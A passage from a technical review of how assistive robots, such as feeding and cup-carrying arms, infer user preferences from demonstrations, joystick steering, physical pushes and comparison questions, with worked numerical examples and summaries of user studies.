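| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

In the crossing task, introducing a limit on foresight produced the largest gain, and letting that limit vary with the situation added about three points more. Near a vehicle, the model gave more weight to shallow planners in the crossing task but to deep planners on the motorway, so these results don't support a simple rule that danger makes people plan less far ahead.

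A robot could use such a model to predict what someone will do next, although direct imitation predicted this better. It is less clear whether the model improves the robot's estimate of what that person wants. The rewards it inferred correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86 with those from standard IRL, only slightly less than repeated runs of the new method correlated with each other. The participants' true reward functions are unknown, so the study can't show which method's estimates are closer to them.

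### Are people teaching or just acting?

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking of literal and pragmatic robots on data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Each person moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would also be paid for the learner's points. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them.

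The model of a teacher adds a bonus to the ordinary reward for each step:

teaching reward = reward + κ × (increase in a literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

where κ sets how much the person cares about teaching. A pragmatic robot interprets people's moves using this formula. As the theory predicts, it did worse with people who were just acting than a literal robot did with people who were teaching. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people *were* teaching, although that difference was not statistically significant.

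One reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does it as the teaching model predicts. That model described only 70 per cent of the teachers better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model better described 90 per cent of the people who weren't asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of teachers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

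The researchers then gave the pragmatic robot a model that mixed teaching with ordinary action. The model predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. The researchers show how this can happen with a small example, which can be adapted to a feeding robot. Suppose diners who want a slow approach press "slower" twice and "stop" once, and diners who want a fast one press "stop" twice and "faster" four times. An accurate model predicts that both kinds of diner press "stop" a third of the time, so a robot that starts with even odds learns nothing from seeing "stop". A less accurate model predicts that diners who want a fast approach press "stop" two thirds of the time. With that model, the robot guesses "fast" whenever it sees "stop", and it is right two times out of three.

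The worse model helps here only because it compensates for a bad prior. Two thirds of the presses came from diners who wanted a fast approach, and a robot whose prior reflected this would do just as well with the accurate model. Designers should therefore test whether a robot infers the right preferences, not only whether it predicts what people do.

These tests measured only how accurately each robot inferred the rewards, so they don't settle Lazarski and Fisac's argument that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong.

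Recent evidence suggests that teaching is more varied than either model allows. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of robots learning, including an arm learning to push a box of medication to where a patient could reach it. When asked how they would help, some people wanted to praise or correct the robot, and others wanted to demonstrate the task, give it a map or explain its goal. Some would have deliberately left it alone to see whether it had learned. A pragmatic robot could easily misread this inaction, because doing nothing signaled a particular dish in the cooking game described earlier. But the participants only described what they would do, and they might act differently with a real robot.

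### From averages to one person

Most of these experiments measure what people do on average in a short task, and none set out to recruit people with disabilities. Even help that looks personal can rest on an average, as in the Lunar Lander study, where the program helped each player using a model fitted to earlier players. This worked because they all played as if the game were slower than it was. Models fitted to each person afterwards gave the same result. Disabled users might have far fewer mistakes in common, especially if they use different controls.

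Measuring one person's biases is harder. Kim and colleagues calculated how much each person's planning depth changed near another vehicle. On the motorway, the change was larger in more impulsive people (a correlation of 0.42 after allowing for their scores in the task). But when they retrained the model on the same data, the new values agreed only weakly with the earlier ones. A robot that relied on this measure might treat the same person differently each time its model was retrained.

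The studies also mostly compare a new model with the noisy-rational model or standard IRL, rather than with another new model. At home, several of these models could explain the same behaviour. For example, a man might always stop the fork too far from his mouth to eat comfortably. He may overestimate the risk of being poked, expect the arm to coast, or be unable to steer it any closer. He may also just like it there, and watching him eat may never reveal which explanation is true. The robot could ask him to steer to a marked spot well away from his face, where it knows the goal and he has little to fear. If he stops short there too, he probably misunderstands the controls or has trouble using them. If he doesn't, the robot still has to find out whether he is afraid of the fork or just prefers it further away.

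## Laboratory experiments: learning from joystick input and physical corrections

A special test takes up the user's time, but a robot can also learn from what people already do while it works, such as steering it with a joystick or pushing its arm when it does something wrong.

### Working out where the user is heading

A robot arm may have seven joints, while the joystick that controls it moves in only two directions, so the user often has to switch modes, for example from moving the robot's hand to turning it. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that the signals can also be noisy or intermittent. In shared autonomy, the robot works out what the user is reaching for and does some of the steering.

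Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many such systems are forms of policy blending. The robot predicts what the user wants, then combines its own suggested movement with the user's command:

movement = (1 − s) × user's command + s × robot's suggestion

Here s is the robot's share of the control, which usually grows with its confidence. For example, s might be zero until the robot is 60 per cent sure of the goal, then rise steadily to one at 100 per cent. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) studied what users consider a good balance and found that it should depend on the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user. Blending is still the typical method, according to *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026).

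With blending, the robot gives little help until it is fairly sure of the goal, and by then the user may have done most of the work. Javdani and colleagues (2018) addressed this with hindsight optimisation, in which the robot helps with all the likely goals at once. The method uses QMDP, the shortcut described in the section on assistance games, to average the value of each movement over the possible goals.

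Suppose two cups stand 40 centimetres ahead of the robot's hand, one 30 centimetres to the left and the other 30 centimetres to the right. Each cup is then 50 centimetres away. The robot considers both equally likely and can move its hand by 10 centimetres:

| Robot's movement | Progress towards left cup | Progress towards right cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
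| Straight ahead | 7.6 cm | 7.6 cm | 7.6 cm |
| Directly towards the left cup | 10 cm | 1.8 cm | 5.9 cm |

Under the blending rule above, the robot's share is zero, so the arm stops if the user pauses to switch modes. With hindsight optimisation, the robot keeps moving straight ahead, which helps the user reach whichever cup they want.

If the user now steers the equivalent of 10 centimetres towards the left cup, a robot using the noisy-rational model, with progress as the reward and a β of 0.1 per centimetre, raises its belief in that cup from 50 to 69 per cent. Blending then gives the robot a share of 23 per cent. With hindsight optimisation, moving straight ahead is still slightly better than heading directly for the left cup, and stays better until the belief passes 70 per cent. A real robot would also consider the directions in between, so its path would curve gradually. The advantage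 of hindsight optimisation depends on where the cups are. If they were on opposite sides of the hand, any movement towards one would take the arm away from the other, and the robot would have to wait under either method.

QMDP gives a robot no reason to gather information, but this matters less here than in the feeding example because the user's steering keeps providing evidence. The robot can rely on that evidence only if the user understands the controls, which the Lunar Lander players in the previous section did not. The robot's early movements may also influence which cup the user chooses, a problem covered in the section on repeated sessions.

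In Javdani and colleagues' user studies, people finished tasks faster and with fewer joystick inputs when the robot used hindsight optimisation than when it used blending, but some preferred blending because it left them with more control. A robot that minimises only time and effort would give these people more help than they want. How much help someone wants is also a preference, and the robot can't infer it just by working out which cup they are reaching for.

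Jain and Argall adapted shared autonomy to individual users of assistive arms. Their method uses Bayes' rule to combine several kinds of evidence about the goal, and it fits the rationality parameter to each person, so the robot draws weaker conclusions from someone whose steering is erratic. They tested it with several of the control devices that disabled people use and found that a device's limits affected how well the robot could infer the goal. They also helped develop a system that let people change the amount of help by speaking to it, which they tried in a small pilot study. With this system, people who prefer less help can ask for it, so the robot doesn't have to infer that preference from their steering.

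The controller in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) adjusts the level of help gradually from the start of the task, whereas the methods it is compared with base the level on distance. *GUIDER* (2026) separates inferring the user's intent from deciding how to help. It gives a probability for each feasible way of grasping an object, and different kinds of shared autonomy can use these probabilities. A designer could therefore change how much a robot helps without changing how it interprets the joystick.

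### Showing the user what the robot thinks

A user who can't tell what the robot has inferred doesn't know whether to keep steering. As Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the user may keep working when the robot has guessed correctly and they could let go, or may not notice a wrong guess until the arm is well off course.

Liu and colleagues make the robot's movements show which goal it has inferred. For each possible movement, the robot calculates how probable the movement would be if a user were steering towards the inferred goal, and how probable it would be if the user were steering towards the goal most easily confused with it. The movement's legibility is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. The robot multiplies legibility by a weight, adds progress, and chooses the movement with the best total.

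In the example with two cups, legibility is proportional to the difference between the robot's progress towards one cup and its progress towards the other. Moving straight ahead has a legibility of zero because it brings the robot equally close to both. If the robot now infers that the user wants the left cup, heading directly for it gives a difference of 10 − 1.8 = 8.2 centimetres. Moving eight centimetres to the left and six ahead instead takes the robot 9.5 centimetres closer to the left cup and one centimetre further from the right one, a difference of 10.5. The robot chooses this exaggerated movement if each extra centimetre of difference counts for more than about a fifth of a centimetre of progress.

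The robot also takes more control when it is more confident and closer to the goal, and takes over completely if the user lets go of the joystick. Liu and colleagues tested the method with 20 people in a two-dimensional simulation and 15 people using a real six-joint arm. Compared with ordinary shared autonomy, the method significantly improved people's understanding of the robot's beliefs and reduced their steering effort.

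A robot can also tell the user which goal it has inferred. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* tested visual and spoken feedback of this kind with 25 people, who each carried out two assistive tasks. Only the feedback varied, while the controller stayed the same. Feedback made it significantly more likely that the person and the robot were aiming for the same goal, and people had to make fewer corrections. Exaggerated movements don't require the user to look away from the arm or listen for a voice, but they can only convey which goal the robot has inferred. They would be less useful for showing a diner what speed the robot has inferred they like.

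### Treating a push as evidence

A robot can infer that someone wants the left cup without knowing how they want it carried. They may want it held low over the table or kept away from a laptop. If the robot carries it the wrong way, a person nearby may push the arm.

Many robots that work near people use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its planned path. The arm gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the path when they let go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that this wastes information, because a push probably means the plan is wrong and the robot should change the rest of its movement.

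Their method uses the usual weighted sum of features and treats the weights θ as the hidden part of a POMDP. Solving it is far too slow for a robot that has to respond during a push, so they use QMDP, keep a single best estimate of θ, and compare whole paths instead of individual actions. After each push, the robot takes three steps.

First, it estimates the path the person wants by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. Moving only the point where the person pushed would put a sharp spike in the path, so the method also moves the points around it, while keeping the two ends fixed. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug along a path with seven points, and a woman pushes it down by 15 centimetres at the middle point. The points on either side of the middle move down by 10 centimetres, the next two by 5, and the ends stay where they are.

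Second, the robot compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

new θ = old θ + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The number α sets the step size. In the derivation, it reflects the robot's initial uncertainty about θ, so a robot with a more confident prior learns less from each push. The rule resembles the gradient in maximum-entropy IRL, which also compares the features a person produced with those the robot expected.

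Third, the robot plans a new path using the new weights.

In the example, let the height feature be the sum of the mug's heights, in metres, at the seven points. The push reduces it by 0.45. If the robot starts with a weight of 0 on height and −1 on tilt, and α is 1, the weight on height becomes −0.45. The robot then carries the mug lower for the rest of the journey, including in places where the woman never touched it. A robot that only bends its path needs another correction whenever the same problem comes up elsewhere. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the robot had to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop, and the robot that learned weights needed fewer corrections.

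They then tested learning against ordinary impedance control with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup while making one of three mistakes: tilting it, holding it too high or passing over a laptop. The participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned, and its path was closer to the one they were supposed to teach. They also rated it higher on a seven-point scale:

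| Rating (higher is better) | Impedance control | Learning from pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Needed little correction | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Worked with the person | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Was predictable | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The predictability scores did not differ significantly. One participant said that if they pushed hard enough, the robot sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode" and then did the task correctly. A person who relies on a robot every day might find such a sudden change alarming, even if it is an improvement.

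The study shows that a robot can use a person's pushes to correct its behaviour within a single movement of about 15 seconds. But it was an easy test of preference learning, because the researchers chose the preferences and showed participants the path to teach, the robot had to learn only one weight for each task, and the comparison robot couldn't learn.

### Changing one weight at a time

It is hard to push a robot arm in a way that changes only one feature of its motion. Suppose the woman who pushed the mug down also tipped it slightly, which increased the tilt feature by 0.10. The update rule would change the weight on tilt from −1 to −0.90, as if she had become more tolerant of spills. She would have to push again to undo this.

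Losey and colleagues' solution is to assume that each push is meant to change a single feature. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, after putting the features on comparable scales:

| | Weight on height | Weight on tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | −1 |
| After updating both | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| After updating one | −0.45 | −1 |

The person can still change several features by making several pushes. In a simulation, a clumsy user who tended to pull the cup towards their own body had to correct the robot at 5.2 time steps on average when it updated all the weights at once, and at 3.6 when it updated one weight at a time. With a simulated user who pushed perfectly, the two methods worked equally well.

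Twelve people then tried both methods on the real arm. When the height and the angle of the cup were both wrong, updating one weight at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the robot was less likely with this method to spoil the angle, which was already right, but it learned the height less accurately. One possible reason is that some pushes meant to lower the cup changed its angle more than its height, so the robot learned nothing about height from them.

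In both tasks, updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. But it didn't significantly reduce the force they used or the time they spent pushing. The researchers had told participants how each method worked. People without this explanation might try to correct two things with one push, and the robot would ignore one of them.

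### When no known feature explains a push

Updating one weight at a time still assumes that the push was meant to correct a feature the robot knows about. If its only feature is height and someone pushes the arm to straighten the mug, the robot will treat any change in height as a preference about height. Milli and colleagues, as described earlier, use a trial period to check for missing features before a robot starts making its own decisions. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) designed a robot that checks for them after every push.

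Their method estimates the rationality parameter β instead of fixing it in advance. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows. If the real push was much larger than this, the person was either very inefficient or trying to change something else. The estimate is

β = k / (2λ × (size of the push² − size of the smallest sufficient push²))

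where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is the assumed cost of effort. Suppose k is 7, λ is 0.1, and the person pushes with a force of size 10. If they push almost straight down, a push of size 9.5 might have been enough to lower the arm as much, and the formula gives a β of 3.6. If they push mostly sideways to straighten the mug, a downward push of size 2 might have lowered the arm as much, and β is only 0.36.

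Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 people and analysed them with and without the relevant feature in the robot's model. They used the results to turn each estimate of β into a probability that a known feature explains the push. This probability then scales the update:

change in θ = α × P(a known feature explains the push) × change in features

If the probability is 10 per cent, the robot changes its weights a tenth as much as it would under the original rule. If it is zero, the push does not change the weights.

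Another 12 people tested this method on a robot arm carrying a cup. In two of the four tasks, the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct. Estimating β then kept the robot's path significantly closer to the intended one, and its weights changed back and forth less. In the two tasks where the robot had the right feature, there was no significant difference between the methods, so estimating β didn't noticeably slow learning. Participants noticed that the robot learned fewer wrong lessons, but did not rate it significantly higher for understanding them or completing the task correctly. One would expect this, since a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

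The robot can also infer the wrong preference when a feature in its model varies with one that is missing. In a related experiment, 12 people demonstrated how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their body. The robot's model included distance from a laptop but not distance from people. With one starting position, its estimate of β was correctly low for every explanation. With another, some of the demonstrations also kept the cup well away from the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that those people wanted this. More varied demonstrations would help to separate the two features, just as watching someone in several environments helps with the ambiguities in IRL.

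A low β also has more than one possible cause. Someone with a tremor or weak shoulder may push inefficiently even when the robot's model includes the feature they want to change. The robot would treat their corrections as unexplained and learn little from them, so the people who find pushing hardest would have the least influence. Fitting the probabilities to each user's pushes might reduce this problem, but would first require some pushes whose purpose is known.

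Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a push could ask for clarification or, if it is working close to someone, ignore the push and continue its task. Asking seems much better for a robot that feeds or lifts people. A push the robot can't explain may mean that it is hurting someone in a way its designers didn't foresee, so it should at least stop.

### Adding the missing feature

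Once a robot detects that a feature is missing, it could try to learn that feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2022. The person guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. From several of these movements, a neural network learns a measure that falls steadily along each one. The robot adds this measure to its list of features and can then learn its weight from pushes or demonstrations as usual.

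Teaching the feature separately needed less data than learning a whole reward function from scratch, and the resulting rewards worked better in new situations. But the person has to realise what the robot is missing and be able to show it by moving the arm. This is fairly easy when the missing feature is distance from a laptop. It would be harder for someone who dislikes how the arm approaches because it makes them feel watched, or who can't yet say what bothers them.

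### Learning from when people step in

The methods above learn only from how a person corrects the robot. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also uses when the person intervenes. If someone lets a fork approach for three seconds and then stops it, something probably got worse during that time.

They turn each correction into a set of comparisons between two situations. Some comparisons come from after the intervention, where the corrected movement should be better than what the robot had planned to do. Others come from before it. One version assumes that the situation got steadily worse, so each moment was better than the next. Another assumes that it improved up to a peak and then got worse. A neural network learns a value V for each situation from these comparisons, using

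P(a is better than b) = F((V(a) − V(b)) / 0.1)

where F is the S-shaped curve that gives the cumulative probabilities of a normal distribution. Two situations with the same value are equally likely to win the comparison, and one that is worth 0.1 more wins 84 per cent of the time. As in the noisy-rational model, larger differences produce more reliable choices. The method doesn't assume that the corrected movement was the best possible, only that it was better than the robot's plan.

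Wang and Fitzgerald tested the method on 876 corrections that 120 people had made while a seven-jointed arm picked up objects and put them down. They checked whether the learned values could locate the goal of the task and predict how soon the person would intervene. In their initial comparison, the errors were:

| Comparisons used | Error in locating the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the intervention |
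|---|---|---|
| After: whole corrected movement against whole plan | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| After: moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before: situation gets steadily worse | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before: situation improves, then gets worse | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

The way people corrected the robot best predicted the goal, and the timing of their interventions best predicted the next intervention. A system that combined the second and third rows did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it had not been trained on. The values also had to be more complicated than a weighted sum of features, which gave an error of at least 1.57 in locating the goal for every kind of comparison.

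A robot that could foresee a correction about a second ahead might slow down or ask a question before the person had to act. But Wang and Fitzgerald analysed recordings and did not use the learned values to control a robot, so they don't know whether people would have needed to make fewer corrections. As Patel and Chernova found in simulated homes, a method can do well on recordings but badly once its own actions change what happens. The tests also covered only the goal of the task and the time of the intervention, so they don't show that the robot learned what individual people liked about the way it moved.

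Timing could be misleading for some care recipients. Someone who takes two seconds to reach a switch will seem to have tolerated two seconds of movement that they disliked. The robot would need to account for each person's reaction time, which may change with tiredness or medication.

### Who can correct the robot?

Many care recipients could not take part in these experiments as designed. A person paralysed from the neck down can't push a robot arm, and someone with weak arms may not be able to push it far. In Losey and colleagues' method, a gentler push bends the path less and so changes the weights less. A designer could make the robot more sensitive for a weaker user, but it would then also learn more from accidental bumps. A caregiver could push the arm on the person's behalf, but the robot would then learn the caregiver's idea of what the person wants.

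In the studies of physical corrections by Losey and colleagues and by Bobu and colleagues, participants came mainly from a university campus and were mostly in their twenties. They corrected two or three features, such as the height and angle of a cup, during movements that lasted a few seconds. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks will have more features, including some that are hard for people to understand, and that their method can't handle preferences about timing. The timing limitation is serious for a feeding robot, because a person can push the fork onto a different path but can't use a push to show that it came too soon.

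## Laboratory experiments: learning by asking questions

Unlike a push, a question can cover timing or anything else the robot can describe or demonstrate, and the robot can ask about whatever it is least sure of. But answering takes time and effort, and some questions are too hard for people to answer reliably.

### Choosing between two movements

In a comparison query, the robot shows someone two movements and asks which they prefer. Under the noisy-rational model, the chance of each answer depends on β and the difference between the two movements' rewards. The robot uses these chances to update its belief about θ, as it did after a click on "slower". One answer carries at most one bit of information, so a robot that picks its questions badly will need many. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so most methods look only for the best next question.

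Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose the question whose answer would remove the most hypotheses. In simulated driving, this found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose or design their own questions. Because people make mistakes, an answer only makes the hypotheses that disagree with it less probable. The expected reduction, known as the volume removed, works out as

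volume removed = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

where P(A) and P(B) are the robot's predictions of the two answers, averaged over its belief. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both answers seem equally likely.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this rule always gives the highest possible score to a question that shows someone the same movement twice. A robot can't predict the answer when people with different preferences would answer differently, but it also can't predict the answer when the two movements are the same. The rule works in practice despite this flaw only because the computer's search usually settles on another question first.

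They chose questions by information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is one when two answers are equally likely and zero when the answer is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say, and the second is how unsure the person would be about their answer, given their preferences. The best question is therefore one that the robot can't predict but the person can answer easily.

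The two rules pick different questions for the diners in the first section, of whom 70 per cent want a fast approach and 30 per cent a slow one. The fork again starts 40 centimetres away, and β is 1:

| Speeds compared (cm per second) | Chance that a person who wants it slow picks the slower | Chance that a person who wants it fast picks the slower | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
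| 14.9 and 15.1 | 51% | 50% | 0.500 | under 0.001 bits |
| 10 and 20 | 73% | 27% | 0.483 | 0.14 bits |
| 10 and 30 | 97% | 34% | 0.499 | 0.29 bits |

Volume removal favours the first question, although nobody could tell the two speeds apart. Information gain favours the last question, because someone who wants a slow approach would hardly ever choose 30 centimetres per second. Choosing that speed would cut the probability that the person wants a slow approach from 30 per cent to 2 per cent, whereas choosing the faster option in the middle question would cut it only to 14 per cent.

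Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people using a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The calculation depends on the assumed β. If β is set too high, the robot will expect people to notice differences they can't see. Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated users answer "about equal", which led to fewer wrong answers.

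They proved a simple rule for when to stop asking. The designer sets a threshold in bits for each question, and the robot stops when no question would provide more information than its threshold. Suppose every threshold is 0.2 bits. The robot asks the last question in the table, which would provide 0.29 bits. If the diner picks 30 centimetres per second, only 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, so no further question can exceed the threshold and the robot stops. If the diner picks 10, the odds are close to even, and the robot asks again.

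However, learning more about θ may not change what the robot does. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, includes an alternative method by Wilde, Kulić and Smith that aims to find the best behaviour rather than the whole reward function. It picks questions according to how much the person would lose if the robot acted on the wrong θ. This is closer to the feeding example in the first section, where the robot needed to ask mainly because a sudden approach could make someone flinch.

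### Treating other evidence as a choice

A robot may also have seen the person steer the arm, push it or switch it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* shows how to interpret all of these with the same formula. The designer has to specify what else the person could have done and which robot movement each option stands for:

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What their choice stands for |
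|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two movements | Picked the other | The movement they picked |
| Demonstrates a movement | Demonstrated any other | The movement they demonstrated |
| Pushes the arm | Pushed it any other way | The planned path, bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off | Let it continue | The movement so far, followed by staying still |
| Says "avoid the laptop" | Given any other instruction the robot knows | All paths that avoid the laptop, with equal probability |

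The robot can then combine the evidence by multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a diner's choice of 10 centimetres per second over 20 has raised the robot's belief that the diner wants a slow approach from 30 to 54 per cent, as the click did in the first section. At the next bite, the diner stops a fast approach halfway. If stopping was worth one point more than continuing for a person who wants a slow approach, and two points less for a person who wants a fast one, the belief rises to 88 per cent.

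Multiplying is correct only if the two actions are independent once θ is known. If the same tremor caused both, the robot has counted one accident twice. The inference can also go wrong if the designer lists options the person didn't have, as with the spilled coffee in Jonnavittula and Losey's study. The paper suggests that a person's choice of how to respond is evidence too. For example, someone who switches the robot off when they could have corrected it probably dislikes the whole movement. But if the off switch is the only control they can reach, their use of it isn't evidence about the alternatives.

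The robot can decide which kind of evidence to request by calculating the information gain from each kind and subtracting the burden on the user. In the paper's simulations, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons may be better from the start for someone whose control is very unreliable.

### Letting people see progress

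The most informative question in the earlier table shows the diner a fork moving at 30 centimetres per second, a speed that neither kind of diner likes best. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem gets worse as the robot learns. The robot learns most when the user compares movements that seem equally good under its current estimate. Under the usual weighted sum of features, these movements can all score close to zero, even when the estimate is nearly right. The user keeps seeing mediocre movements and may conclude that the robot isn't learning.

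Another method, CMA-ES, searches for good movements directly. It draws candidates from a normal distribution over movement features, asks the user to rank them, and shifts the distribution towards the favourites. The movements improve, but they can be so similar that people rank them wrongly. Dennler and colleagues' version, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidates, sorts them into a few groups and shows the user the centre of each group, so the options are easier to tell apart.

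They first tested three methods with 100 simulated users, who each made 30 rankings of four options. The accuracy score averages how well the estimated weights matched the true ones over the whole process, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

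CMA-ES-IG was less accurate with few features and more accurate with many, but it showed users better movements in every case. It also chose each question in a few thousandths of a second, whereas information gain took six seconds with 32 features.

Fourteen students then taught an arm how to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught a small tabletop robot to make happy, sad or angry gestures. They ranked three movements at a time:

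| Average rating (higher is better) | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot adapted to me (0–8) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Easy to use (0–8) | 5.1 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Overall preference (0–2) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The difference in ease of use between CMA-ES-IG and information gain was not significant, but the students clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG overall. The study did not show that the robot learned their preferences more accurately with CMA-ES-IG. The tasks had four or six features, a range in which the simulations favoured information gain. Dennler and colleagues report that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 less accurate than information gain in four other simulated tasks, but their own figures for choosing a robot's voice, 0.80 and 0.85, differ by 0.05. People may still teach better, and for longer, if they can see the robot improving, but experiments with simulated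 users can't test this.

### When importance depends on the situation

Someone may not mind a robot arm passing over a cold stove but want it well away from a hot one. A robot that gives distance from the stove a single fixed weight will get one of these cases wrong. It could learn separate weights for each temperature, but then it would have to start again whenever something else changed.

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the weights fixed and adjust the features:

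reward = θ₁ × adjusted feature₁ + θ₂ × adjusted feature₂ + …

A small neural network adjusts each feature according to the situation. For example, the adjusted distance between the arm and the stove should differ greatly between two steps away and ten when the stove is hot, but be the same for both when it is off. Similarly, the speed of a spoon might matter much more when it holds soup than when it holds bread.

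To teach an adjustment, a person compares two situations and says which one better respects a single feature, such as keeping away from the stove. They can also say that the two are equal, for example to teach the robot that distance from a cold stove doesn't matter. The robot then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons.

With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many of these ordinary comparisons as methods that learned a shared set of features from many tasks. After five to ten comparisons, it was up to 15 per cent more accurate. Both kinds of method had first been trained on the same number of questions, at least 100. But the simulated users' preferences had exactly the structure that the new method assumes, which gave it an advantage.

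Twelve people aged 22 to 65 then taught the method how far a utensil should stay from a person depending on its sharpness, and how far the robot should stay from a stove depending on its heat. They answered 100 questions about each feature, after 50 practice questions, and judged the results on a screen. Their ratings improved with more questions but levelled off between 50 and 100. Half had broadly the same preference about distance from a person, while the other six described five variations. A robot could therefore start from a common pattern, but it would need to ask each user about their own preference.

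### Working out what a request means

If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, the robot has to decide whether to ask which one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early system for such requests. A language model writes four possible next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave, and labels them A to D. The system adds option E for anything not listed. The model then picks a letter, and the system records the probability the model gives to each one. The system compares letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

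These probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide which options to take seriously. The designers collect 400 example requests and label the correct option for each. Suppose they want the robot to succeed at least 85 per cent of the time. They look for a threshold that the correct option reached in 341 of the 400 examples. (In practice, they set a slightly stricter one to allow for an unlucky set of examples.) If this threshold is 0.12, the robot considers every option with a probability of at least 0.12:

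- With 0.90 for the plastic bowl and 0.06 for the metal one, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot goes ahead.
- With 0.55 and 0.30, both remain, so the robot asks.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the robot may then ask more often. KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than other methods. But the guarantee assumes that people answer correctly and that new requests resemble the 400 examples. It also applies only to the average over all requests, so the robot could meet its target while misunderstanding most requests from one person with unusual habits.

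"Help me with the laundry" is harder because the words don't narrow down what the person wants. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, use the person's past behaviour to interpret such requests. Their system watches which tasks someone does alone and which they give to the robot. A model that takes both images and text rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as lifting, bending and remembering. A simple statistical model then learns which demands make this person likely to ask for help. When the request is ambiguous, the system generates candidate tasks and ranks them by

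overall score = relevance to the situation × probability that this person wants help with it

In the first scenario, the user had asked for help whenever a task involved reaching up, so the system tended to suggest taking a piece of clothing off the top of the dryer. In the second, the user had avoided bending, and the system usually offered help with a sock on the floor. In the third, the user had avoided heavy lifting, and the system offered help with the detergent. At least one of the top two suggestions suited both the user and the task in 9 of 10 trials of the first scenario and in all 10 trials of each of the others. Without the second part of the score, there were seven trials of the first scenario in which neither suggestion involved reaching up.

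The system took about a minute to respond. A faster version took 20 to 24 seconds but did worse, with 8, 10 and 7 successes. The researchers judged whether each suggestion was suitable, and no outside users took part. The method can also infer the wrong reason for someone doing a task alone. For example, a person recovering from an injury may bend down for exercise or because the robot is too slow.

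### Learning from everyday activity and speech

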